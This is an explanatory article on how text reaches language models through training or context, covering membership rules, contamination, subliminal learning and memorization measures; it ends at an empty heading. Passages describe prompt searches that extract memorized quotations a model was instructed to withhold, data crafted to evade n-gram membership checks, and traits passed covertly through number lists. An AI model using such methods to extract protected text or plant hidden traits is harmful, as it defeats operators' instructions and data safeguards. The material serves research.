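# What it means for a model to have seen something: training exposure and context exposure

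## Training data and context: the two routes by which text reaches a model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A text, such as a newspaper article, can reach a model by two routes. In training exposure, the developer trains the model on the article, or on information derived from it, so that the article helps to set the model's internal numbers. In context exposure, the article is in the input while the model produces an answer, because a user pasted it there or a search tool fetched it.

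People say that a model has "seen" an article whether the article was in its training data or its context, and the resulting answers can look identical, but they support very different conclusions. A model that answers an exam question correctly may have solved it, trained on the answer key, or read the key on a web page that a search tool fetched. A letter pasted into one chat also poses a different privacy problem from a letter in the training data.

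### Tokens, weights and one step of training

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of words in a given number of tokens depends on the software that splits the text. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* puts a million tokens at roughly 555,000 words for the company's current Claude models and about 750,000 for older ones.

A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes these numbers and the code that uses them. The code takes a sequence of tokens, combines it with the weights, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In OpenAI's example, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", the words "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible. Before training, the predictions are close to random. Training repeatedly adjusts the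 weights until the predictions improve.

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The Dunmarrow Bridge opened in 1934." (There is no such bridge, which will be useful later.) At each position in the sentence, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really does come next, and takes the negative logarithm. The sum over all positions is the loss:

L(θ) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

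Here θ stands for all the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. Treat "1934" as a single token, and suppose that the model gives it a probability of 1 percent after "opened in". It then adds about 4.6 to the loss. At 2 percent it would add about 3.9. The program next computes the gradient, written ∇L, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves all the weights a short distance the other way:

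θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η is small, so the step is small and makes "1934" only slightly more probable as a continuation. In practice, the program averages the loss over a large batch of texts, so the step depends on many unrelated sentences as well as the one about the bridge. Most training programs also carry part of each step over into the next few.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how training updates affect a model's knowledge of a single fact. They resumed the training of OLMo, an open model with published data and intermediate versions, and added passages about things that do not exist, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, to batches of 2,048 sequences. The probability the model gave to the invented facts jumped shortly after an update on such a passage, but much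 of that gain could fade as training continued on other text. When they repeated the same passage every hundred steps, ten times in all, the gains accumulated.

Training does not store the sentence in a file that someone could open. OpenAI stresses that its models do not retain copies of their training data. That is a fair description of the storage format, but a model can still reproduce some training passages word for word.

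Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues with a smaller, chosen set, often example requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. All of these stages change the weights, so training exposure can happen at any of them. An exam question might enter as part of a web page in pretraining, or later as a practice task in reinforcement learning. Then the model may never process the official answer as text, and the answer may affect the weights only through the score.

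### The context window

Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can reference while it generates a response, including the response itself, and contrasts this "working memory" with the training data. Besides the user's message, the window can include a system prompt with the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model can call, the results those tools return, uploaded documents, passages a retrieval system has selected from a collection, and earlier turns of the conversation. A chat seems continuous because the application resends those earlier turns with each new message. Many of Anthropic's current models accept up to a million tokens, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

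Users see only part of a model's context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with the company's coding agent, in which a 4,200-token system prompt loads first and stays hidden from the user. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports a similar case in which Claude Fable 5.1 described detailed rules for a tool that its published system prompt doesn't mention. Asked where the rules came from, the model replied that its context also held unpublished blocks, including ones on web search and past chats. A model's account of its own input isn't proof, but hidden context is a likely source of such specific rules.

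Processing all this text does not change the weights. A model turns its input into activations, temporary numbers that it computes from the text and the weights together. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) explains that activations can hold a fact for a later question without any update to the weights. Providers do release new weights, but *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) says this happens centrally, on a cycle of weeks to months, rather than after each conversation. Tablan (2026) explains in *Learning on the Job* that, as a result, an AI agent that works out how to handle a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow, unless it has an external memory.

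Information from a conversation can reach a model again in two ways. Some products save notes from one session and put them into the context of the next. Developers can also use the conversation as training data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on chats when users allow it. Such a chat starts as context exposure and becomes training exposure only when a developer uses it to update a model.

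### What the route changes

The obvious difference is how long a fact lasts. A fact in the weights stays there across sessions for as long as the provider serves that version of the model, while a fact in the context is gone once the text leaves the window. The next generation of a model has its own weights, so developers must encode the knowledge again. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) argues for this reason that written records should remain the authority.

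The routes also differ in whom they affect. A provider typically serves the same weights to many people, so one training text can influence answers to all of them. A page that a user pastes into a chat affects that chat. The system prompt falls in between because it is context, but the operator may use the same text for every user.

Training on a text can also affect a model's answers on unrelated topics. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short, unusual texts, one at a time. After training on a text that linked the color vermilion with joy, a model began to give vermilion as a color for polluted water and human skin. The more surprising the key word was in its text, the more it appeared in other answers, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce this pattern. The pattern was much weaker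 when the same texts were placed in the prompt instead, though it was still visible for some words.

Context exposure is easier to check than training exposure. Whoever operates a system can print the input and search it for the bridge, but there is no equivalent for the weights. OpenAI states that a model retains no access to its training data once training ends, so the model can't look the article up either. The developer's own records might show whether the article was in the training data, but outsiders rarely get them. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a legal disclosure, gives broad categories of source and a total in the trillions of tokens, which would not help anyone find a particular article.

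Deleting a page from the input, along with any earlier replies that repeat it, removes it from the next request. Removing information from a model's weights is far harder. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points to the significant cost of retraining. Developers can edit weights directly, but *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, describes knowledge stored inside the model as often less transparent and harder to edit safely than knowledge stored outside it.

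### The knowledge cutoff

A model is trained before its release, so its training data end at some date. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which little or no text entered the data, but it is not a sharp boundary. Anthropic publishes two dates per model, the end of the training data and a "reliable" cutoff, through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the data, while the reliable cutoff is February 2025. A likely reason for such gaps is that people keep writing about any given month for years, so the final months of the data are thinly covered.

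Text about events after a model's training cutoff has to reach it through the context. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for a model with a reliable cutoff at the end of May 2026, contains a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on June 12 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. According to the prompt, Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". A user who asks about the suspension will probably get a fluent, correct answer, but its wording may not show that the information came from the context rather than the weights.

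### One invented fact in four conditions

Researchers distinguish parametric knowledge, which a model can produce from its weights alone, from contextual knowledge, which it can produce because the information is in its input. To tell them apart, a tester can ask the same question twice, such as "In what year did the Dunmarrow Bridge open?" The closed-book test supplies no reference material, while the open-book test puts the article about the bridge in the input before the question.

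Using an invented bridge lets the tester control whether a model has seen the opening year. A real bridge's opening year might appear on hundreds of web pages, and nobody could be sure that a model had never trained on one. Two copies of a model could be trained identically, except that one copy's data includes the article. The tester can then ask each copy the question with and without the article in the input, which gives four conditions.

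| Where the article is | Test | Expected answer | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | Closed-book | 1934, if training left enough of a trace | Parametric knowledge |
| Context only | Open-book | 1934 | Contextual knowledge |
| Both | Open-book | 1934 | Little about the source: either route could supply the year |
| Neither | Closed-book | A guess, or "I don't know" | How often guessing alone succeeds |

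A correct closed-book answer is good but not conclusive evidence of training exposure here. The year exists nowhere else, but a model can produce a plausible year that happens to be correct, so a careful tester would invent several bridges and compare the results with the "neither" condition.

A wrong closed-book answer does not prove that the article was missing from the training data. The article may have been there and its effect on the model may have faded, as happened with the Martian government in OLMo. The question may also reverse the order in which the article states the fact. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* notes that models trained on "A is B" do not automatically answer "B is A", so a model could fail on "Which bridge opened in 1934?" but answer the original question correctly. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing facts from pretraining data into models, leniently counts a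 fact as learned if the model answers at least one question about it correctly.

Open-book answers show how well a model reads but provide almost no evidence about its training, since both copies of the model should answer "1934". A wrong open-book answer also doesn't mean that the article was missing from the context. *KScope* (2025) compared answers to the same questions with and without supporting text. Adding the text made consistently correct answers more common across all the datasets and models, but in some cases it also led to more random guessing, possibly because the text was long.

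In the "both" condition, the two sources agree, so the answer can't show which one the model used. Researchers can address this by making the sources disagree. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on biographies of 50,000 invented people. They tested it on those people with no biography in the input, on other invented people whose biographies appeared only in the input, and on the original people with altered biographies in the input. In the bridge example, the input would be an article that gives the year as 1951. A reply of "1934" would then suggest that the model used its weights, and "1951" that it used the article. This test measures which source the model uses when the two conflict, which may not be the one it uses when they agree.

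Longer answers often draw on both context and training data. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o four short facts about the Boeing 717 and asked it to describe the aircraft. The reply repeated the facts and added a capacity of 117 passengers, which was not in the input. The researchers attribute a statement to the context if it follows from the input, and to the weights otherwise. This rule is workable, but under it a statement is attributed to the context even when the model would have produced it without that context.

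### Four meanings of "has the model seen this?"

The question can mean any of four things, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others.

1. **Was it in the data?** This concerns what the developer fed into training. The best evidence is the training data themselves; the model's answers are indirect evidence at most.
2. **Did it leave a trace?** The article about the bridge may have been in the data without making "1934" any more likely in the finished model. Finding out takes a comparison with a model that never had the article, or a good estimate of how such a model would behave.
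3. **Is it in the input?** Whoever can print the full context can check. The user often can't.
4. **Did the answer depend on it?** An article can be in the training data, in the input or in both and still make no difference to a particular reply. For the input, the test is to remove or change the article and ask again. For the training data, the same test would require another model, trained without it.

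## When a text counts as part of the training data

Membership, the property of being in the training data, always depends on a rule for when two texts count as the same. Without such a rule, even someone with a full copy of the training data can't say whether the Dunmarrow Bridge article is in it. A copy of the article with one changed comma should probably count. A Portuguese translation is harder to decide, and so is a rival newspaper's report of the bridge's opening.

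### Exact matches and shared runs of tokens

Under the strictest rule, exact match, a text is a member only if the data contain the identical sequence of tokens. This is easy to check, but a single stray character defeats it. Many developers and researchers prefer looser rules based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, use a simple version in which one shared n-gram is enough. Write Gₙ(x) for the set of n-grams in a text x, and D for the training data. Then:

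x is a member of D if Gₙ(x) ∩ Gₙ(d) ≠ ∅ for at least one text d in D

If n is the full length of x, this is exact match again. Smaller values of n make the rule looser.

Take the sentence "The Dunmarrow Bridge opened in 1934 and carries two lanes of traffic", count each of its twelve words as a token, and ignore capitals and punctuation. Suppose that the training data contain only one sentence with any resemblance to it. The verdict then depends on that sentence and on n:

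| Sentence in the training data | Longest shared run | n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 12 (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | 12 words | Member | Member | Member |
| "Locals recall that the Dunmarrow Bridge opened in 1934 and closed twice for repairs" | 7 words | Member | Non-member | Non-member |
| "The old tunnel carries two lanes of traffic" | 5 words | Member | Non-member | Non-member |
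| "Traffic first crossed the Dunmarrow span, which has two lanes, in 1934" | 2 words | Non-member | Non-member | Non-member |

At n = 5, a sentence about a tunnel is enough to make the bridge sentence a member. The last sentence has the name, the year and the number of lanes, yet it doesn't count at any of the three settings. Setting n to 2 would catch it, but would also catch every text with the words "in 1934". False matches are a problem for long texts too. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out that a text outside the training data can have 100 percent n-gram overlap with it, because the matching pieces can come from different documents.

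*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a refined rule for finding test questions in the training data. The software looks for a shared 8-gram, extends the match token by token, and gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones. The developers delete any document with a high enough score, but they concede that a paraphrased or translated question still "will not be found".

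### Deleting texts and training again

The completion test is another way to judge membership. The tester gives a model the beginning of a text and checks whether the model produces the rest. If the rest is long and hard to guess, success seems to be good evidence that the text was in the training data. Liu and colleagues examined whether this test agrees with the n-gram rule.

The researchers trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, using the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They took the first 50 tokens of every document, gave the model the first 25, and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. The model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced the other 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 of these 50-token sequences. The researchers deleted those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch on what remained.

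They did this with several filters. The exact filter deleted only full 50-token matches, while the stronger ones deleted any 50-token window that shared a shorter run with one of the sequences. The new 1.6-billion-parameter models could still complete some of the deleted sequences after every filter:

| Filter | Training tokens kept | Deleted sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| n = 50 (exact) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
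| n = 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| n = 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| n = 5 | 69% | 1.1% |

Results were similar for the other model sizes, from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 5-gram filter came closest to eliminating completions, but it removed almost a third of the training data.

Many of the sequences that survived the exact filter were stock text. One, from a genealogy site, was a series of questions about the origins of the Irish McSweeney family, its crest and its coat of arms. The site has the same page for other surnames, so deleting the McSweeney text left many near-copies in the training data. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution survived because other pages quoted it with small differences. The sequences that survived the 5-gram filter were mostly patterns that a model could continue without a copy, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. A list of the first US presidents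 with their terms of office also survived, but a model could have assembled it from facts in many other documents.

The researchers searched the original data for close variants of a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found some every time. They found no creative generalization, which they define as a completion that neither neighboring texts nor a recognizable pattern could explain. That finding may not apply to today's far larger models, and the search covered only a handful of sequences because it was so resource-intensive.

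So the 40 percent figure is less startling than the paper's title. Where near-copies remained, the n-gram rule was wrong, since most people would say the Sixth Amendment was still in the data. For the ten times table, the problem is the completion test, because completing the table is poor evidence that a model was trained on any particular text.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) account for near-copies by defining membership with a measure of distance between sequences and a tolerance, both chosen by the tester. A sequence is a member if the training data contain any sequence of the same length within that tolerance. A tolerance of zero requires an exact match, while a looser one would count the Sixth Amendment as a member even after the exact filter. For predictable text, they require a comparison with similar sequences known to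 be outside the training data before anyone concludes that a model has memorized it.

### Building a text out of non-members

Liu and colleagues also chose recent texts that their models had almost certainly never trained on, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. For each text they made up to 2,000 corrupted copies, none of which shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original. They then fine-tuned existing models, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, on the corrupted copies alone. In many settings the models could then complete the original word for word or nearly so, sometimes after only a few training steps. Larger models generally did better, and some kinds of corruption hardly worked at all.

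The researchers don't think a better measure of similarity would solve this. Whoever prepared the data needed the original to make the corrupted copies, and so built information about it into the collection. The researchers call this auxiliary information and argue that membership definitions don't account for it. A rule that compares the original with one corrupted copy at a time can miss information that the copies provide together.

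This can happen without an adversary, since the web contains many slightly different copies of the same text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested how well an outsider could detect a reference text after a model had trained on altered copies of it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90. Replacing four tokens in the copies lowered it only to 0.87. With about a third of the tokens replaced, the score was still 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy, so several altered copies can make a text easier to detect than one exact copy does.

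### Paraphrases, translations and summaries

Developers now produce paraphrases on purpose. *K2-Horizon* draws on large public collections of web text, and about three quarters of the tokens its developers kept from them are synthetic. Other models produced this synthetic text by rephrasing web pages, translating them into English or turning them into questions and answers. A new model could easily be trained on a rewritten version of an article but not on the original.

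In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question. One of their examples is a pair of programs that flatten a nested list. The programs share little wording because one keeps a stack of unfinished items and the other calls itself. The researchers searched data used for Olmo 3, a newer version of OLMo, and found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. They then applied text-matching rules from published model releases to the pairs they had found. The most effective rule removed 6.5 percent of the pairs for problems from the programming contest site CodeForces, and no rule removed as much as 1 percent of the pairs for MBPP.

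Training on rewritten questions can raise a model's accuracy about as much as training on the originals. After Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, its accuracy on those questions was 86 to 88 percent, about the same as after training on exact copies. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 66 percent overall. But accuracy rose just as much on the other half of MuSR, so the model had probably learned how such problems work rather than the answers to particular ones. On a set of logic puzzles, training on rewritten versions barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones made the model worse.

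A Portuguese version of the bridge article would share little wording with the English one beyond the name and the year. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a trillion-token collection of text translated across 36 languages, and warns that translated test questions can go undetected by overlap checks and still inflate scores. Its creators released the collection without removing such questions. For one controlled experiment, they did remove test questions from the English source text, which made no consistent difference to training. The risk is real, but its size depends on what the source text contains.

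A summary keeps only some of an article's information. For example, "Dunmarrow Bridge (1934) reopens after repairs" includes the bridge's opening year but not its number of lanes. If we judge by content, we can say whether the year was in the training data, but there is no single answer for the article as a whole.

The source of the information can also matter. Suppose a reporter who attended the opening wrote a separate article. A summary of the original article gives the model training exposure to that article, because the summary is derived from it. The reporter's article does not, even if the model learns the same year from it. This difference matters a great deal for a copyright claim over the original, but not for predicting whether the model will answer "1934".

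### Facts and traits that no single text contains

A model can learn a fact that none of its training texts state. For *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave five real cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on about 5,000 examples per city. The examples gave each city's distance or direction from known places, all at least 2,000 kilometers away. No example identified City 50337 as Paris, but the fine-tuned models still beat the researchers' baseline on questions about which city it was, what country it was in and what people ate there.

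The ability was unreliable. In a related task, the model failed to work out certain mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs. It also essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the distance examples in the prompt instead of training it on them. However, they didn't let it reason step by step, so current models might do much better. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) notes that models can similarly describe a habit they learned from examples, even though no example described it.

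A single distance narrows the city's location only to a huge circle, but a few thousand distances together fix a point on the map. The documents therefore identified City 50337 collectively, although no single document did. Similarly, a developer who deletes every document that states a dangerous fact could leave behind others that together imply it.

Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), where a text in one model's context changed the weights of another. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, without the prompt, and it developed a preference for owls. The word "owl" had been in the teacher's context but never in the student's training data.

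This normally requires the two models to start from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that in the original experiments the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Researchers disagreed about how robust the effect was. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

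Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that this conclusion was wrong. They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. With the smallest LoRA adapter, the student named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. The effect therefore doesn't need LoRA, but it depends heavily on the training setup, and its mechanism is still in dispute.

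Skills can also pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, and filtered out anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers improved from 27 to 60 percent accuracy at counting letters. In another test, a student partly learned a randomly generated numerical function, but only when it trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens. A student trained on the teacher's text alone learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function.

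### Membership by text, by content and by effect

These cases suggest three definitions. By text, an article is in the training data if something there matches it under a stated rule. By content, it is in the data if the information is there, in whatever words. By effect, training material counts if the model would behave differently without it. The definitions give different verdicts on the same material:

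| Training material | What it might stand for | By text (8-gram) | By content | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The original article | Rarely | Yes | Often, but not always |
| Translation | The original article | Almost never | Yes | Possible |
| Summary | The original article | Rarely | In part | Only for what it keeps |
| Distances to City 50337 | The fact that it is Paris | No | Only taken together | Yes, unreliably |
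| The teacher's numbers | Its love of owls | No | Not to a human reader | Yes, in some training setups |

The advantage of the text definition is that two people who apply the same rule to the same data will get the same answer. But no value of n gives sensible results in every case. A small n wrongly includes the tunnel example, and a large n wrongly excludes the Sixth Amendment. Someone who knows the rule can also prepare data to get around it.

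A content definition handles paraphrases and translations much better, but what a text reveals depends on what the reader already knows. The distances identify Paris only to someone who knows where other cities are. The number lists may pass on a preference for owls only to a model that shares the teacher's origins. If the reader is clever enough, a textbook contains every result that follows from it, so almost any exam question in the subject counts as "in the data". Ordinary cases also require judgment. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to label duplicates, and it missed 30 percent of the CodeForces pairs that the researchers themselves had labeled as overlapping but not equivalent.

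The effect definition is closest to what most people want to know, and it would settle the owl case, but it fails when the data contain more than one copy of a text. If there are two identical copies of the bridge article, and either is enough to teach the model the year, then deleting just one would not change the model's answer of "1934". Neither copy makes a difference on its own, so by this definition neither was in the training data, even though deleting both would change the answer.

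Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how much this happens in practice. They trained more than 1,500 models, varying separately whether an exact item and its near-copies were in the data. In image classifiers, near-copies largely took the place of the exact picture. With eight of them in the data, the exact picture's detectability fell from 0.55 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models still showed a detectable extra effect from the exact wording, but a standard membership test didn't isolate it. When set to wrongly flag 5 percent of absent news articles, the test flagged 99.7 percent of absent articles whose near-copies were in the data. For paraphrases with little shared wording, the error rate in a similar check was 10 percent.

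Measuring the effect of deleting all the copies at once could fix this, but it requires a text or content rule to decide which texts count as copies. An effect rule also needs a threshold for the size of the effect, since nearly any training text changes the weights a little. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) measures exposure by the number of copies in the data and finds that the result of a test based on the model's loss barely changes between one copy and a thousand. So under a strict effect rule, an article copied hundreds of times might not count as part of the training data.

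It is therefore best to use "membership" only for the text definition, always stating n or the tolerance, and to ask about content and effect separately. A developer who has deleted every 8-gram match for the bridge article can then truthfully report that the article is not a member at n = 8, even though the model may still answer "1934".

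## What training on a text leaves in the model

A text can be in the training data under every rule and still leave nothing that a tester can find. It can also leave facts without their wording. Meta trained its Llama models on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B the novel's opening sentences, and the model continued with a different story. But it named the narrator James Stark and gave him the nickname Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt. The model may not have learned the hero's name from the novel, since any review would mention it.

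Memorization is the trace that a particular training text leaves in a model. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the same text can count as memorized by one measure but not by another.

### Extractable memorization

In the usual definition, a text is extractably memorized if someone can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. Taken literally, this is too generous, because a good model will repeat any sentence on request. Researchers therefore usually prompt the model with only the words that come before the passage. The probability that it continues with the passage y is the product of its probabilities for each token:

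P(y | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

This product shrinks quickly. If the model gives every token a probability of 90 percent, it will produce a 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues set the probability threshold by testing similar text that the model cannot have memorized. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5 percent of the older passages and about 1.8 percent of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictable text. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorization.

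Under the refined definition, the passage must be more probable than comparable text from outside the training data, and the model must be nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The two conditions can give very different results. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the researchers set the threshold using a book by the same author published after Llama 3.1's cutoff. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages covering 68.5 percent of the older novel exceeded the threshold. But the threshold was a probability of 10⁻²¹, and a passage that improbable would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce. Within 100,000 attempts, the model could be expected to reproduce 12.3 percent of the book word for word.

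### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare models that trained on a text with models that did not. They define the counterfactual memorization of a training example x as:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures the model's performance on x. For M, the researchers used the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly, given the true preceding text. The first term is the model's expected performance on x when S includes x, and the second is its expected performance when S does not.

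Suppose that a collection has 400 copies of a famous quotation and a single copy of a letter giving someone's address in Dunmarrow. Each model trains on a random quarter of the collection. With invented but plausible accuracies, the calculation might go like this:

| Example x | Accuracy with x | Accuracy without x | mem(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the quotation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| The only copy of the address | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

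The quotation is extractable, since every model can recite it, but it has almost no counterfactual memorization because a model that misses this copy still trains on about 100 others. The address has high counterfactual memorization because no other copy can replace it. It may still not be extractable, because a model that predicts 85 percent of the address's tokens correctly may never produce all of it.

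As with the two copies of the bridge article, the quotation's low score means only that deleting one copy would change little. The model may still have memorized the text.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, every model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. An all-capitals press release about job discrimination scored 0.65. A report on new stock options scored 0.04, because the site had published many others from the same template. Some of the most difficult texts also scored low, because the models predicted them badly even after training on them. Training hundreds of versions of a modern large model would be far too expensive, so the measure is mainly useful for small experiments.

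### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose a measure that works on a single finished model:

ACR(M, y) = length of y ÷ length of the shortest prompt that makes M produce y

Both lengths are in tokens. If the shortest prompt for a 24-token sentence has 6 tokens, the ratio is 4. The researchers count a training text as memorized when its ratio is above 1. The prompt doesn't have to make sense to a person, and in practice a search program looks for it.

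By this ratio, a model that repeats a sentence from its prompt does not count as having memorized it, because a prompt that includes the whole sentence is longer than the sentence. The ratio can also detect memorized text that a model withholds. When Llama 2 7B was instructed in its system prompt not to give famous quotes, it refused an ordinary request for one, but the search still found a short prompt that produced the quotation.

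But a high ratio doesn't always mean memorization. A model can write out the numbers from 1 to 1,000 after a very short instruction, and Schwarzschild and colleagues leave such cases aside. They found that text posted after a model's training generally did not compress. But Cooper and colleagues found a short enough prompt to make Llama 2 13B produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place years after the model's training. Researchers therefore also need to compare the ratio with ratios for unseen text. The ratio can also miss memorization, because the search may fail to find the shortest prompt and a near-perfect copy does not count.

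### Repetition and capacity

Repetition makes memorization much more likely. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports how often models correctly continued passages from their training data for 50 tokens. Comma, an open model, did so in 0.9 percent of attempts when the passage occurred once in the data and 48.5 percent when it occurred at least ten times, though only 26 passages were repeated that often. For OLMo 3, the rate rose only from 0.2 to 2.8 percent, so other factors also affect memorization.

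What a text leaves in a model also depends on how much other text the model trains on. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 94 percent of the sequences memorized by a 6.9-billion-parameter model occurred at least once per 5 million training examples. *Hubble* (2025) tested the effect directly by training eight models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without inserted passages. It found that the same inserted text leaves a weaker trace when the training set is larger.

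Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how repetition affects the storage of facts. They trained models on invented biographies whose facts each contained a known amount of information. A birth date, for example, was one of 67,200 equally likely possibilities, so specifying it takes about 16 bits. Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100.

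An exposure here is one presentation of the fact, usually in new wording. A model can therefore learn a birth date thoroughly without training on the same paragraph twice, and can answer questions about it without being able to recite any paragraph that states it. Junk text in the training data harms rare facts most. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact had 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each had 1,000.

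Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, report a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token holds 11 bits, so each string holds 704 bits. The strings have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting a string must come from memorizing it. They calculated how many bits the trained model would save in encoding each string, summed the savings, and increased the number of strings until the total stopped rising.

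The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different quantities, so the gap between them doesn't mean that either is wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the information in facts, not the wording around them. Morris and colleagues count every improvement in predicting an exact string, even if the model could never recite it. Their capacity experiments also used tiny models, with at most 20 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their approach with random labels instead of random text and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two better-known estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits for factual storage, despite the difference in what they measure.

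Even a rough estimate of capacity shows why models can't memorize most of what they train on. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. The estimate may be far off for a model of this size, but a tenfold error would hardly change the conclusion. In their experiments on real text without duplicates, models trained on enough text completed training passages about as often as unseen ones. A model can memorize a long passage word for word only if it uses far more than an average share of its capacity on that passage, which can happen when the passage is repeated in the training data.

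### How much of a book models can reproduce

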